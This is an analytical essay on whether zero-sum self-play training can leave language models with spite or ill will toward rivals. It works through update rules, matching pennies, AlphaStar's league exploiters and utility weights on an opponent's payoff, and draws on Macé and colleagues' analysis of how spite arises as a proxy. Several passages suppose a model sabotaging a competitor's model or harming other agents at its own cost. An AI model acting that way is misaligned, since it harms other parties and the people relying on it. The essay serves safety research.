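# Does playing zero-sum games against its own copy make a language model hostile to rivals?

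## Self-play, zero-sum games and what counts as a disposition

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against a current or earlier copy of itself. This method produced some of the strongest backgammon and Go programs of their day, and since about 2024 researchers have applied it to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The games are often zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Developers mostly use self-play to improve the models' reasoning, but a model trained to make an opponent lose might also develop some ill will toward its rivals.

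### How training changes a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each way it might continue. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network learns to predict how books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting this material well requires modelling the people in it, including their goals and personalities. They call such a modelled character a persona. In the next stage, post-training, developers adjust the weights further so that the model answers in the persona of a helpful assistant. Adjusting the weights of an already trained model is called fine-tuning.

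Fine-tuning changes the model's policy, the rule stored in its weights that gives the probability of each response in each situation. In a text game, the situation is a written description of the rules and the board, and the response is usually some reasoning followed by a move.

There are two main ways to change a policy $\pi$. The simpler is imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. Someone collects situations $s$, each with a good response $y^*$, and training shifts the weights to make $-\log \pi(y^* \mid s)$ small on average, which makes the good responses more probable. The model needs a teacher and learns to do what the teacher did.

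Reinforcement learning needs only a score. The model produces a response, the response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The aim is the highest average score, however the model achieves it. Often the score is available only after many actions. A player may make thirty moves before learning that it lost, and the training method then has to divide responsibility for the loss among all thirty. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls this the "temporal credit assignment" problem and names it as one of the main reasons reinforcement learning had had so few practical successes up to then.

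### Zero-sum and general-sum games

Game theorists describe a game by its payoffs, the numbers that each player receives for each combination of choices. In the table below, two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match, and Column wins if they differ. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
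| Row shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Chess, Go and tic-tac-toe are zero-sum if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. No outcome is better for both players than another, so they have no reason to cooperate.

In a general-sum game both players can gain, or both can lose, depending on what they do. Suppose that two players come upon the same supply of something useful, and each can share it or try to grab it all:

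| | Column shares | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Row shares | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row grabs | 3, 0 | −1, −1 |

The totals now range from 4 down to −2. Each player would like to be the only one who grabs, but both would rather share than fight. Many everyday situations have this structure, including many that look like pure contests to the people in them. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton mention in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that human negotiators often make a "fixed-pie error", which means they overestimate how far their interests are opposed.

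Scoring determines whether a game is zero-sum, whatever its story. In one of the training games in *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. They value the goods differently, so a trade can leave both with more of what they want. The finished game is still zero-sum because it is scored as a win for one player and a loss for the other, or as a draw.

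### From backgammon to language models

Tesauro wrote two backgammon programs, one that learned by imitation and one that learned by self-play. Neurogammon, the first, learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon started with random play, chose the moves for both sides and learned from who won. After 200,000 games, a version given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, without training on any expert moves. Later versions, with some hand-designed features added, came close to the best human players. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by self-play in 2017. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that after three days of playing only itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *SPADE* (2026) traces self-play from there through the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft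 II to language models. An early example with language models is Adversarial Taboo, a word game in which one player tries to lure the other into saying a secret word. Liu and colleagues then trained models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker and the trading game, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, had a language model write 26 further games.

Self-play takes different forms in these systems. In Liu and colleagues' system, one set of weights plays both sides, and only the prompt specifies which player the model is. The simulated wrestling robots in OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* each had a separately trained network, although they too met earlier versions from the same training. The difference matters because two networks can in principle learn to beat each other in particular, which is much harder to make sense of when one network plays both sides.

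Li and colleagues give three reasons why developers want this kind of training. The game engine determines who won, so nobody has to grade the results. Play produces as much data as the developer is willing to pay for. And because the same model plays both sides, the opponent improves along with the learner, which keeps the task from becoming too easy. A fixed opponent, whose policy does not change during training, lacks this last advantage because the learner can find a weakness and keep exploiting it. Something similar can happen even when both sides learn. OpenAI found that its robots had tailored their strategies to specific opponents and failed against new ones, and it solved this by giving each robot a variety of opponents, some from earlier in training.

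### Four meanings of "competitive"

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including ones unlike the training. Every model trained on tic-tac-toe has a policy for the game, but a habit that appears only in tic-tac-toe is not a disposition. Self-play can teach skills that carry over to new situations. OpenAI exposed a robot that had learned sumo wrestling through self-play to simulated wind, which had not been part of its training. It stayed upright, while robots that had learned only to walk fell over immediately. The question about language models is whether an attitude can carry over as the robot's skill at balancing did. "Competitive" is too vague a word for that attitude because it covers at least four different things.

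The mildest behavior that could be called hostile is playing to win inside a game. Within its first few thousand games, TD-Gammon learned to "hit", which means landing on a lone enemy piece and sending it back to the far end of the board. The move hurts the opponent, and the program made it because it raised the program's estimate of its own chances of winning. This doesn't show how such a player would act once the game is over.

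Caring only for one's own payoff is broader, because it also applies outside games. In the sharing game, such a player grabs if it expects the other to share (for a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and shares if it expects the other to grab (for 0 rather than −1). It may do others a great deal of harm, and in a powerful system this could well be the more dangerous trait. But the harm is a by-product of pursuing its own payoff, and the player would help others just as readily if that gave it a higher payoff.

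Unlike pure self-interest, ill will toward whoever is the opponent counts the other side's loss as a benefit. Suppose a player maximises its own payoff plus $w$ times the other's payoff. Pure self-interest is $w = 0$, and kindness is a positive $w$. If Column is going to grab, Row gets $0 + 3w$ from sharing and $-1 - w$ from grabbing, so Row grabs only if $w$ is below −1/4. It then gives up one point to make Column lose four. This is spite in the full sense, because Row values Column's loss for its own sake, enough to accept a loss itself. A weight between −1/4 and 0 would not change this choice, but it would lead Row to hurt Column wherever Row could do so without losing points. Psychologists use the term "social value orientation" for the weight a person gives to another's payoff relative to their own, and they measure it with choices much like this one.

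Finally, a model could bear ill will toward a particular party because of who that party is, whether its own copy, another company's model, or people. It could be fair to opponents in general and still treat one of these badly. Macé and colleagues similarly distinguish generalized spite, a wish to frustrate other agents' preferences in general, from group-specific spite, which targets agents associated with a certain group.

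A rival-directed disposition is a tendency to treat another agent worse because it is a competitor, even where this brings no gain. Only the two kinds of ill will can meet this definition. Playing to win and self-interest do not, because the harm stops when it no longer brings a gain. Ill will toward whoever is the opponent qualifies if it carries over to new situations, and ill will toward a particular party qualifies if competition is the reason for it. For example, a model would qualify if it sabotaged another company's model because that model was a competitor, in a task where it gained nothing by doing so. Vengefulness, which Macé and colleagues list as a further form of spite, would not qualify, because it is a response to a perceived wrong.

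"Ill will" here describes a pattern of choices, whether or not a language model feels anything. Marks and colleagues caution that it may be a mistake to attribute goals and values to the network itself, but that it is sensible to attribute them to the character the network is playing, as readers do with a character in a novel.

### The two positions

Nobody in this argument disputes how the training works. The disagreement is over what remains in the weights afterwards.

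On one view, self-play teaches general skill and no hostility. The same weights play both sides, so every win for the model is also a loss for it, and it has no particular rival to beat. Its opponent has no name or history and plays differently after every update, so a grudge would have no fixed target, and it would not win any extra games. To win from either side against an opponent that keeps improving, the model has to read the position correctly, work through the cases and estimate the odds, which are equally useful skills in mathematics. Liu and colleagues likewise treat competitive pressure as a means of building reasoning that carries over to other work. Their subject is reasoning, and the claim about hostility is an extension of it. The extension is a natural one, because if competition is only a means of training reasoning, one would not expect hostility to remain after the training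 ends.

The opposing view starts from the behaviour that training rewards. Over many thousands of episodes, the model works out, often in words, how to make another player lose, and then does it. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give the response in a training example, and they predict that training on the example makes the assistant more like that character. This is how they explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, leads to many other kinds. A character who repeatedly plots an opponent's defeat may be a good sport who likes games, or may be someone who wants others to lose. The second trait would also appear in negotiations, joint projects and dealings with people. On this view, sharing weights with the opponent doesn't prevent the problem, because the model plays the same character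 on both sides.

Macé and colleagues raise a similar worry without appealing to characters. In a zero-sum game, reducing the other player's reward is a direct proxy for doing well, so training could select for a system that values reducing that reward for its own sake. They think that including many zero-sum games in the training mix could push models toward generalized spite. One remedy they propose is to replace these games with tasks that select for the same abilities, except where a safety method itself relies on a contest, as in debate between two models.

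## What the training signal rewards when one model plays both sides

The two positions differ on what remains in the weights after self-play. Part of the answer follows from the update rule, without an experiment, because the rule determines which tendencies training strengthens and which cancel out.

### One update, step by step

A training system like the one Liu and colleagues built first picks a game, such as tic-tac-toe. It then prompts the model to move, specifying whether it is the first or second player. *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on their method, does this with a short role label at the start of the prompt. After the model moves, the system updates the board and prompts the same model to move as the other player. When the game ends, the system gives +1 to the winning player and −1 to the losing player, or 0 to both for a draw.

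One game therefore yields two training records. Each holds what the model saw and wrote from one seat, together with that seat's score.

The system next subtracts the seat's average result, called the baseline. Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so suppose the first player currently averages +0.3 and the second player −0.3. A win from the first seat then counts as 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. From the second seat, a win counts as 1.3 and a loss as −0.7. Training raises the probability of responses in records with positive numbers and lowers it for those with negative numbers, in proportion to the number's size.

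Li and colleagues write the update as

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(R(\tau_i)-b_i\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $N$ is the number of records in the batch, $\tau_i$ is one record, $R(\tau_i)$ is its score, and $b_i$ is the baseline for that game and seat. The probability that the model gives to the responses in the record is $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make those responses more probable. The average of these directions, each weighted by $R(\tau_i) - b_i$, is $\hat{g}$, so a record that scores below its baseline counts in the opposite direction. Training moves the weights a small step along $\hat{g}$, and the next batch of games begins with the slightly changed model in both seats.

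Liu and colleagues use a separate running average as the baseline for each game and seat. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which uses the same technique, warns that a single baseline for both seats would bias the gradient. Li and colleagues are more accurate in saying that a baseline that doesn't depend on the moves in the record leaves the update correct on average and changes only how noisy it is. The noise can still ruin a training run. When Liu and colleagues left out the seat baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it began to answer with only a move.

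Li and colleagues also subtract an estimate of how good the position already was, so a move in a nearly won game earns less credit. With both corrections, training still rewards the model for doing better than expected in whichever seat it is playing.

The update applies to the whole response, including the reasoning. If the model wrote a sentence about its opponent's weak position in a game it won, that sentence becomes more probable along with the move. Because each game gets a single score, only an average over many games can separate the sentences that helped from those that had no effect. Some training methods add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which would limit incidental changes in tone, but Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero.

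### Why each seat needs its own objective

The model collects both the +1 and the −1 from every decisive game, so its return averaged over both seats is always zero, and no change to the weights could improve it. Li and colleagues therefore define the objective for one seat at a time. The update treats one seat as the learner and the other seat's moves as part of the environment, like the board. It then swaps the seats, does the same again, and adds the two results.

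A careless implementation can lose the training signal altogether. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that writes a single answer covering both players' strategies. If the system scores that answer once as Row's and once as Column's, the two updates are the same direction in the weights multiplied by $r$ and $-r$, so they always cancel exactly. The proof doesn't extend to systems like Liu and colleagues', where the two players produce different responses and the update can favour the winner's over the loser's.

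Treating the other player as fixed also makes the training competitive. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) shows that if one set of weights plays both sides of a symmetric game, and training accounts for how changing the weights changes both players instead of treating one as fixed, the update is equivalent to maximising the sum of the two payoffs. That sum is always zero in a zero-sum game, so the model learns nothing, while in a general-sum game it learns to cooperate with itself.

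The sharing game from the previous section (2 each for sharing, −1 each for grabbing, 3 and 0 if only one grabs) shows the difference. Suppose the model shares with probability $s$ in either seat. If training treats the other seat's behavior as fixed, sharing earns $2s$ on average and grabbing earns $3s - (1-s) = 4s - 1$. Grabbing earns more than sharing when $s$ is above one half and less when $s$ is below it, so training settles at sharing half the time, which earns each seat an average of 1. If training instead counts the effect of a change on both seats, each seat's average payoff is $-2s^2 + 5s - 1$, which rises until $s = 1$, where the model always shares and earns 2 in each seat.

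*Best Response Shaping* reports a similar contrast in the Coin Game, where a player can collect its own coins or take the other player's. Agents whose training included the joint objective scored 0.33 against their own copies, compared with 0.34 for full cooperation. Agents trained without it failed to cooperate with their copies and exploited an opponent that always cooperated.

The standard self-play update computes each seat's gradient exactly as it would if the copy were an unrelated opponent that played the same way. This weakens one reading of the argument from shared weights, that a model can't learn to work against an opponent that is itself. If shared weights protect against hostility, they must do so through what happens when the two seats' updates are added together.

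### Matching pennies in numbers

Suppose that in matching pennies, the coin game from the previous section, the model shows heads with probability 0.6 whether it plays Row or Column. Row wants the coins to match, so heads wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, for an average payoff of +0.2. Tails averages −0.2. For Column, who wants the coins to differ, heads averages −0.2 and tails averages +0.2.

| Seat | Average from heads | Average from tails | Average at present | Direction of update |
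|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.04 | more heads |
| Column | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.04 | more tails |

To compare the sizes of the two updates, let $p$ be Row's probability of heads and $q$ Column's. Row's average payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, and Column's is the negative of that. With $q$ fixed at 0.6, raising $p$ increases Row's payoff at a rate of $2(2q-1) = 0.4$. With $p$ fixed at 0.6, raising $q$ changes Column's payoff at a rate of −0.4, so the two updates are equal in size and opposite in direction.

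If the prompt doesn't show which seat the model is playing, $p$ and $q$ are the same number and the updates cancel. The model stays at 0.6 on average, however long it trains, even though an opponent who noticed the habit could win 0.2 a game from it.

If the prompt does name the seat, the model can learn a separate habit for each. Row's share of heads rises and Column's falls. Once Column shows heads less than half the time, Row does better with tails and moves toward it, which gives Column a reason to turn back toward heads. The two shares cycle around the point where both are one half. This point is the game's only equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that self-play can cycle like this without settling in games where players lack some information about each other.

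Training against a fixed opponent gives a different result. If Column shows heads with probability 0.6 in every game, Row gains an average of 0.2 a game by showing heads and loses 0.2 by showing tails. Training therefore pushes Row to always show heads, which stores a fact about one opponent in its weights. Against a player who shows tails 60% of the time, the same habit would lose an average of 0.2 a game. Liu and colleagues saw a version of this in language models, whose win rate against a fixed opponent kept climbing after their gains elsewhere had levelled off.

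Training can also teach matching pennies without an opponent. Nie and colleagues have the model write down a strategy for each player and score how close the pair is to equilibrium. If the model has both players choose heads with probability 0.6, Row could gain 0.16 by switching to all heads, and Column could gain 0.24 by switching to all tails. The total of 0.4 becomes 0.1 on their scale, so the answer scores 0.9 out of 1. After training on games with two or three options per player, and with four attempts at each game, the model found near-equilibrium strategies in 37% of unseen games with five options, up from 2%. Results ranged from 14% to 58% across runs, and a model that learned by copying a solver's answers reached 61%. Still, the experiment shows that a reward can teach some strategic calculation without making anyone lose, which is the kind of substitute that Macé and colleagues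 recommend.

### Skills that help in either seat

Heads and tails cancel because the same action is good for one seat and bad for the other. But most of what a player has to learn helps in both seats. In tic-tac-toe, for example, both players benefit from checking whether they can win on the next move.

Suppose the model makes this check in half of its games, whichever seat it plays, and that a player who checks beats one who doesn't 70% of the time, with no draws and no advantage to moving first. A player who checks then wins 50% of its games against a copy that also checks and 70% against a copy that doesn't. That is 60% overall, for an average score of +0.2. A player who skips the check averages −0.2. These scores are the same as for heads and tails, but here the updates from the two seats point the same way and add up, so self-play in effect reinforces a general skill twice.

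Once the model checks in every game, each seat again wins half the time. The habit remains because a player that skipped the check would win only 30% of its games, for an average reward of −0.4. Training can therefore keep putting strong pressure on how the model plays even when each side wins half its self-play games.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a general version of this distinction. They call a game transitive if every player $v$ has a single strength rating $f(v)$ and the result of $v$ against $w$ is $f(v) - f(w)$. The change to $v$ that improves its result fastest is then the one that raises $f(v)$ fastest, whoever $w$ is, so $v$ learns the same thing from any opponent. In a cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, gains against some opponents are offset by equal losses against others, so the choice of training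 opponent matters a great deal. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they remark that few games are purely one or the other.

The claim that self-play teaches general skill is strongest for the transitive part. In the cyclic part, self-play does train the model to exploit its opponent's weaknesses, as Row did when it moved toward heads. But the opponent is the current copy, and each weakness disappears as the copy learns. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes this in rock-paper-scissors, where a program that favours rock is replaced by one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. Such a program always has an opponent to exploit, but it doesn't build up lasting knowledge of any particular opponent.

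### Particular rivals and opponents in general

A learner benefits from knowing a particular rival only if it can recognise that rival and the rival stays the same long enough for it to use what it knows. In poker, a developer has to add to the usual training to meet these conditions. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, point out that the strongest poker programs treat each hand separately and ignore how the opponent played earlier ones. To train a program that exploits individual opponents, they gave it a memory of past hands and added games against deliberately flawed players that never adapted. In Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker, it won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand from such players, compared with about 0.5 for a program trained only in the older way. It also did well against flawed players it had never met, so it had learned how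 to read weak players rather than just memorising the ones in its training.

Language-model self-play meets neither condition. The model can still study its opponent within a game. In one of Liu and colleagues' multi-round poker games, the model noted that its opponent had held a king twice and considered exploiting the opponent's habit of calling bets. Training can reinforce that way of thinking, but the model starts the next game with no memory of what it noticed about this opponent.

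In an evenly balanced game, self-play doesn't reinforce a tendency to harm Player 1 even when the model is Player 1. The tendency helps the model win as Player 0 but makes it lose as Player 1, so the two updates cancel, as they did for the model that couldn't tell its seats apart in matching pennies. A tendency to harm the other player helps the model from both seats, so its updates add up, as they did for the habit of checking for a win.

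The argument from shared weights therefore holds for particular rivals but not for opponents in general. A good way to find strong moves in a zero-sum game is to ask before each move what would leave the other player worst off. A model that reasons this way wins more often on both sides, so training makes the reasoning more common. Sharing weights doesn't reduce this effect, and if anything makes it more uniform, because play from both sides updates the same parameters.

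The pressure applies only to whatever helps the model win. Suppose that in half of its games the model writes that it wants to crush its opponent, and that this has no effect on its moves. Once the baselines have removed any difference between the seats, the remark appears in as many wins as losses, so the expected update on it is zero. It may become more or less common by chance, but to grow steadily it would have to improve the model's play or tend to appear alongside something that does. Such an association is plausible for a model that learned to write from human text, where talk of crushing an opponent may often come with close attention to the opponent's weak points. We can't tell from the update rule how strong the association is, or whether a habit of working toward the other player's loss turns into a wish for it.

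### League training

Some systems do train one agent to beat another specific agent. The best-known example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how the team trained it in a "league". Agents trained by plain self-play tended to lose the ability to beat their own earlier versions, so the team trained twelve agents side by side and regularly saved frozen copies as further opponents. Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900 players.

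Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each of the game's races. They spent 35% of their games in self-play and half against past players from the whole league, with more games against those they found hardest to beat. Most of the remaining games were against old opponents they could no longer beat and against past exploiters.

Another three, the main exploiters, played only against the main agents, or against earlier, easier versions of them while the exploiters were still losing heavily. When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, the system saved a copy to the league and reset the exploiter to its starting weights so that it would learn to exploit a new weakness. The last six, the league exploiters, trained to exploit weaknesses that the whole league shared.

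A main exploiter's only job is to find the main agents' weaknesses. A strategy that beats them earns the same reward even if every other player in the league could easily defeat it, and Vinyals and colleagues note that exploiters may find specialist strategies that are not robust. Ordinary self-play lacks this pressure to specialise because it has no separate agent to specialise against. In a simplified test of AlphaStar, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, from 1,540 to 1,824.

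DeepMind designed the exploiters to expose the main agents' flaws, and compares them to friends who help a player practise. But it rewarded them for beating the main agents, whether or not those agents improved. Trained behaviour can differ from the developers' purpose in this way in any competitive training, including self-play meant only to improve reasoning.

The league also limited how far an exploiter's specialisation could spread. The resets erased it from the exploiter's weights, and DeepMind tested only the main agents against people. Those agents had trained against a wide variety of players. During the tests, AlphaStar didn't receive its opponents' identities.

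Separately trained networks can also adapt to one another without being designed to, as OpenAI's wrestling robots did. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that racing agents trained together learned to coordinate, but only with their training partners. To fix this, it used a league-like setup in which the learner raced against its own earlier versions 75% of the time and against a pool of 20 fixed policies the rest of the time. Four of those policies had learned to drive fast laps without accounting for other racers.

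Some recent work on language models also gives up fully shared weights. *PopuLoRA* (2026) trains a population of models that share a frozen base, but each has its own small set of extra weights. A single model that set its own problems drifted toward ones it could already solve, so the method has one member propose a problem and a different member judge it. Over time the members diverge and specialise. If a developer had such a population play zero-sum games, each member would play the same few others repeatedly, and training could reward it for learning what works against a particular opponent.

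## Why a zero-sum game cannot separate wanting to win from wanting the rival to lose

Self-play may strengthen a model's habit of working toward the other player's loss without making the model want that loss for its own sake. No record of zero-sum games can show whether the model has that desire, because the best moves are the same for a player who wants only to win and a player who wants its rival to lose.

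### One ranking for many motives

Take the formula from the sharing game, in which a player values its own payoff $x$ plus $w$ times the other's payoff $y$:

$$U = x + wy$$

In a zero-sum game $y = -x$, so

$$U = x - wx = (1-w)\,x$$

When $w$ is below 1, the factor $1-w$ is positive, so the player ranks outcomes by its own payoff. A selfish player ($w = 0$) maximises $x$, a spiteful one with $w = -1$ maximises $2x$, and a fairly kind one with $w = 0.5$ maximises $0.5x$. All three prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, and they rank gambles the same way because the factor multiplies every expected payoff equally. Even a player who cares nothing for itself and wants only to reduce $y$ maximises $-y$, which equals $x$. Preferences differ only when $w = 1$, where the player doesn't care who wins, and when $w$ is above 1, where the player tries to lose.

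The same thing happens whenever the payoffs add up to a fixed total. If two players divide 100 points, then $y = 100 - x$ and $U = (1-w)x + 100w$. The last term is the same for every division, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The reward in self-play depends only on $x$. Two models with the same skill but different values of $w$ earn the same average score, so the reward does not favor either one. A developer who studied every move of a strong player would learn only that its $w$ is below 1.

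### Choices that pull the motives apart

A player's choices in a general-sum game can reveal $w$. Suppose a player can have either (5, 5) or (4, 0), with its own payoff first. It values (5, 5) at $5 + 5w$ and (4, 0) at 4, so it takes (4, 0) only if $w$ is below −0.2. It then gives up one point to reduce the other player's payoff by five. If the choice is between (6, 0) and (5, 5), it takes (5, 5) only if $w$ is above 0.2, because $5 + 5w$ must be more than 6.

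| Weight $w$ | Choice between (5, 5) and (4, 0) | Choice between (6, 0) and (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.2 | (4, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Between −0.2 and 0.2 | (5, 5) | (6, 0) |
| Above 0.2 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

A player who takes (6, 0) may be spiteful or merely selfish, and only the other choice distinguishes the two. A player who can give up $c$ points to take $d$ points from someone else will do so only if $w$ is below $-c/d$. The fewer points a player must give up to do the same harm, the milder the ill will the choice can detect. When $c = 0$, any negative $w$ is enough.

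Using a single number for how much someone weighs other people's payoffs is a simplification, because people weigh a friend's payoff differently from a stranger's. To test for hostility toward rivals in particular, an experimenter could offer a model the same choice twice, describing the other party once as a competitor and once as a stranger, and see whether the model gives up more of its own payoff to harm the competitor.

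### Four routes to spite

If zero-sum games don't determine $w$, something else must. Writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce spite.

One is that spite can work as a commitment, because others may give way to an agent they know will fight even when fighting leaves it worse off. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) gives an example of two people fishing in the same lake. A fisher who puts in effort $x$ while the other puts in $y$ earns $(10 - y/2)x - x^2$, so each one's fishing reduces what the other can catch. Two selfish fishers settle at an effort of 4 and earn 16 each. If one of them instead has $w = -1/2$ and the other knows it, the spiteful fisher raises their effort to about 4.52 and the selfish one cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful fisher then earns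 16.02, slightly more than if both were selfish, and the selfish one's earnings fall to 14.98.

Spite can therefore spread through a selfish population, although two such spiteful fishers would earn only 14.8 each when they met. Competition over a shared resource favours spite in this model, and in this lake no other weight can displace a weight of −0.2. If each person's effort instead made the other's more productive by the same amount, the weight that could not be displaced would be +1/3, so teamwork favours kindness.

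The result depends on the fishers knowing each other's preferences. If the neighbour can't see the spite and keeps to an effort of 4, the spiteful fisher puts in 4.5 and earns 15.75, which is less than 16. Alger's review concludes that selfish preferences prevail when preferences are hidden. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) shows that a stable outcome must then be an equilibrium of the actual payoffs. Drawing on this work, Macé and colleagues note that evolution in these models doesn't select for preferences about others if those preferences can't be observed.

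That seems to rule out the commitment route for two-player zero-sum self-play. An opponent has nothing to gain from knowing $w$, because every value below 1 leads to the same best moves. The update also treats the other seat's policy as fixed, so it gives the model no credit for changing what its copy has learned to expect. In the lake, a hidden spiteful fisher earns less than a selfish one and would eventually disappear. In a zero-sum game the two earn the same, so the theory gives no reason for spite to grow or shrink.

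In the second route, spite may be a direct proxy for reward, meaning a goal that differs from the training target but leads to the same high scores. This route doesn't depend on what anyone else believes. In Macé and colleagues' main example, a developer keeps the highest scorer from a group of agents. Any agent can improve its chances by lowering the others' scores, so wanting to harm them leads to some of the same behavior as wanting to do well. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two goals lead to the same behavior, because every point the rival loses is a point the agent gains.

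A model could also pick up spite by imitating people who retaliate when it doesn't benefit them, or by inferring from human feedback that people approve of it. Imitation matters for language models because they learn from human writing before they play any games. Finally, spite could result from a failure to generalise correctly. Macé and colleagues suggest human vengeance as a parallel, since it may have evolved to deter attackers, but people sometimes take revenge far out of proportion to the offence. Such a failure could also magnify a small pressure toward spite from one of the other routes.

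### Would a kind model stay kind?

Developers usually apply self-play to a model that already behaves helpfully. If the model starts with a positive $w$, one can argue that self-play gives it no reason to change, because a kind player can try just as hard to win at chess as a spiteful one, and people often do when they play friends. The argument is correct once the model plays perfectly, because no change in $w$ could then raise its score.

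Real training is finite, however, and most of it takes place while the model still makes mistakes. Consider a player who must choose between a winning move, worth +1, and a losing move, worth −1. Suppose it picks the winning move more reliably the more the difference matters to it, with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2b(1-w)}}$$

where $b$ stands for how carefully it plays. With $b = 1$, a kind player with $w = 0.5$ finds the winning move 73% of the time, a selfish player 88% and a spiteful player with $w = -1$ 98%. In this example training does push $w$ down, since lower values win more games. But a selfish player who becomes twice as careful, with $b = 2$, also reaches 98%. The score doesn't indicate whether the player improved by caring more about beating its opponent or by playing more carefully.

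A language model may not contain anything like $b$ or $w$, but the same problem can still arise. Suppose a helpful model sometimes points out a threat its opponent has missed, and loses games as a result. Training will remove the habit, but it could do so either by teaching the model not to give hints in this game or by making it less inclined to help others in general. Both changes earn the same reward, so training may produce whichever one the model learns faster. "Make the other player lose" is a simple rule that the model can use from the first game, while good judgement about positions takes much longer to learn. However, a model that already knows how people play board games may need only a small adjustment to play to win, without changing anything else.

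The importance of this early stage depends on how path-dependent training is, which Macé and colleagues leave open. If training is highly path-dependent, early motives such as "harm other agents in these circumstances" may become the system's lasting goals. If it isn't, the result depends only on which policies do best on the training objective and which of those the network tends to learn. In a zero-sum game, every $w$ below 1 is compatible with the best policy, so the network's tendencies would then determine which $w$ it learns. Macé and colleagues say they would reconsider their line of work if networks turned out not to form such proxy motives even after long training in environments that mix cooperation and conflict.

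They also expect proxies based on other agents' preferences to be more likely when those preferences are easier to observe. The rules of a board game define exactly what the opponent wants. This doesn't revive the commitment route, but it does mean a model could learn to frustrate those wants without having to work out anything difficult.

People discussing AI safety online have had a similar argument about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. One argued that it could never learn kindness, because it wins only when another player loses. In this person's view, it would have learned to accommodate other players' aims if some had wanted to win at Go while others wanted the stones to form a smiling face. Another replied that AlphaZero hadn't developed hatred or envy either, and that predicting what others want is different from caring about it. Brewers, for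 example, depend on their yeast without being kind to it. On this view, kindness has to come from the reward itself.

Another participant thought that zero-sum training could teach the goal of defeating others, and proposed making the games non-zero-sum and also rewarding each player a little for the other's score. The second change would achieve nothing without the first. In a zero-sum game, if a player scores $x$, its opponent scores $-x$. Adding a tenth of the opponent's score makes the player's reward $x - 0.1x = 0.9x$, so the best moves stay the same.

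The reply about hatred and envy is right about AlphaZero but gives little reassurance about language models. AlphaZero only chooses moves on a board, so it never has to choose between outcomes like (5, 5) and (4, 0), and its play is consistent with any $w$ below 1. A language model that has learned the same game can later negotiate a contract, where its behaviour depends on $w$.

### How ranking makes harm pay

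Developers can turn a game that isn't zero-sum into a zero-sum contest by rewarding only finishing ahead. Suppose a player must choose between an outcome where both players get 5 points and one where it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Under this rule, the first is a tie and the second is a win, so a selfish player chooses the second. If the points themselves were the reward, only a spiteful player would choose it. Liu and colleagues' trading game is zero-sum for the same reason.

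Caspar Oesterheld describes the problem for tournaments in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. In his example, programs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Occasionally a program gets the chance to take 100 points from its opponent, undetected and without losing any of its own. If the organisers pay entrants in proportion to their points, a program has no reason to do this. If they reward rank, it always has a reason, because the victim may drop below it in the table. It would even give up a few of its own points to do so.

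The incentive weakens as the number of entrants grows, since a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival. A contest with only two entrants is fully zero-sum. Oesterheld notes that a contest with many entrants can also become nearly zero-sum if just two of them have a realistic chance of winning and the two can recognise each other.

His remedy is to split the entrants into groups A and B. Programs in A play only against programs in B, but the organisers rank each group separately, so no program gains by lowering its opponent's score. The results are less precise, because each program meets only about half as many opponents. The incentive could return if outsiders combined the two rankings to name an overall winner.

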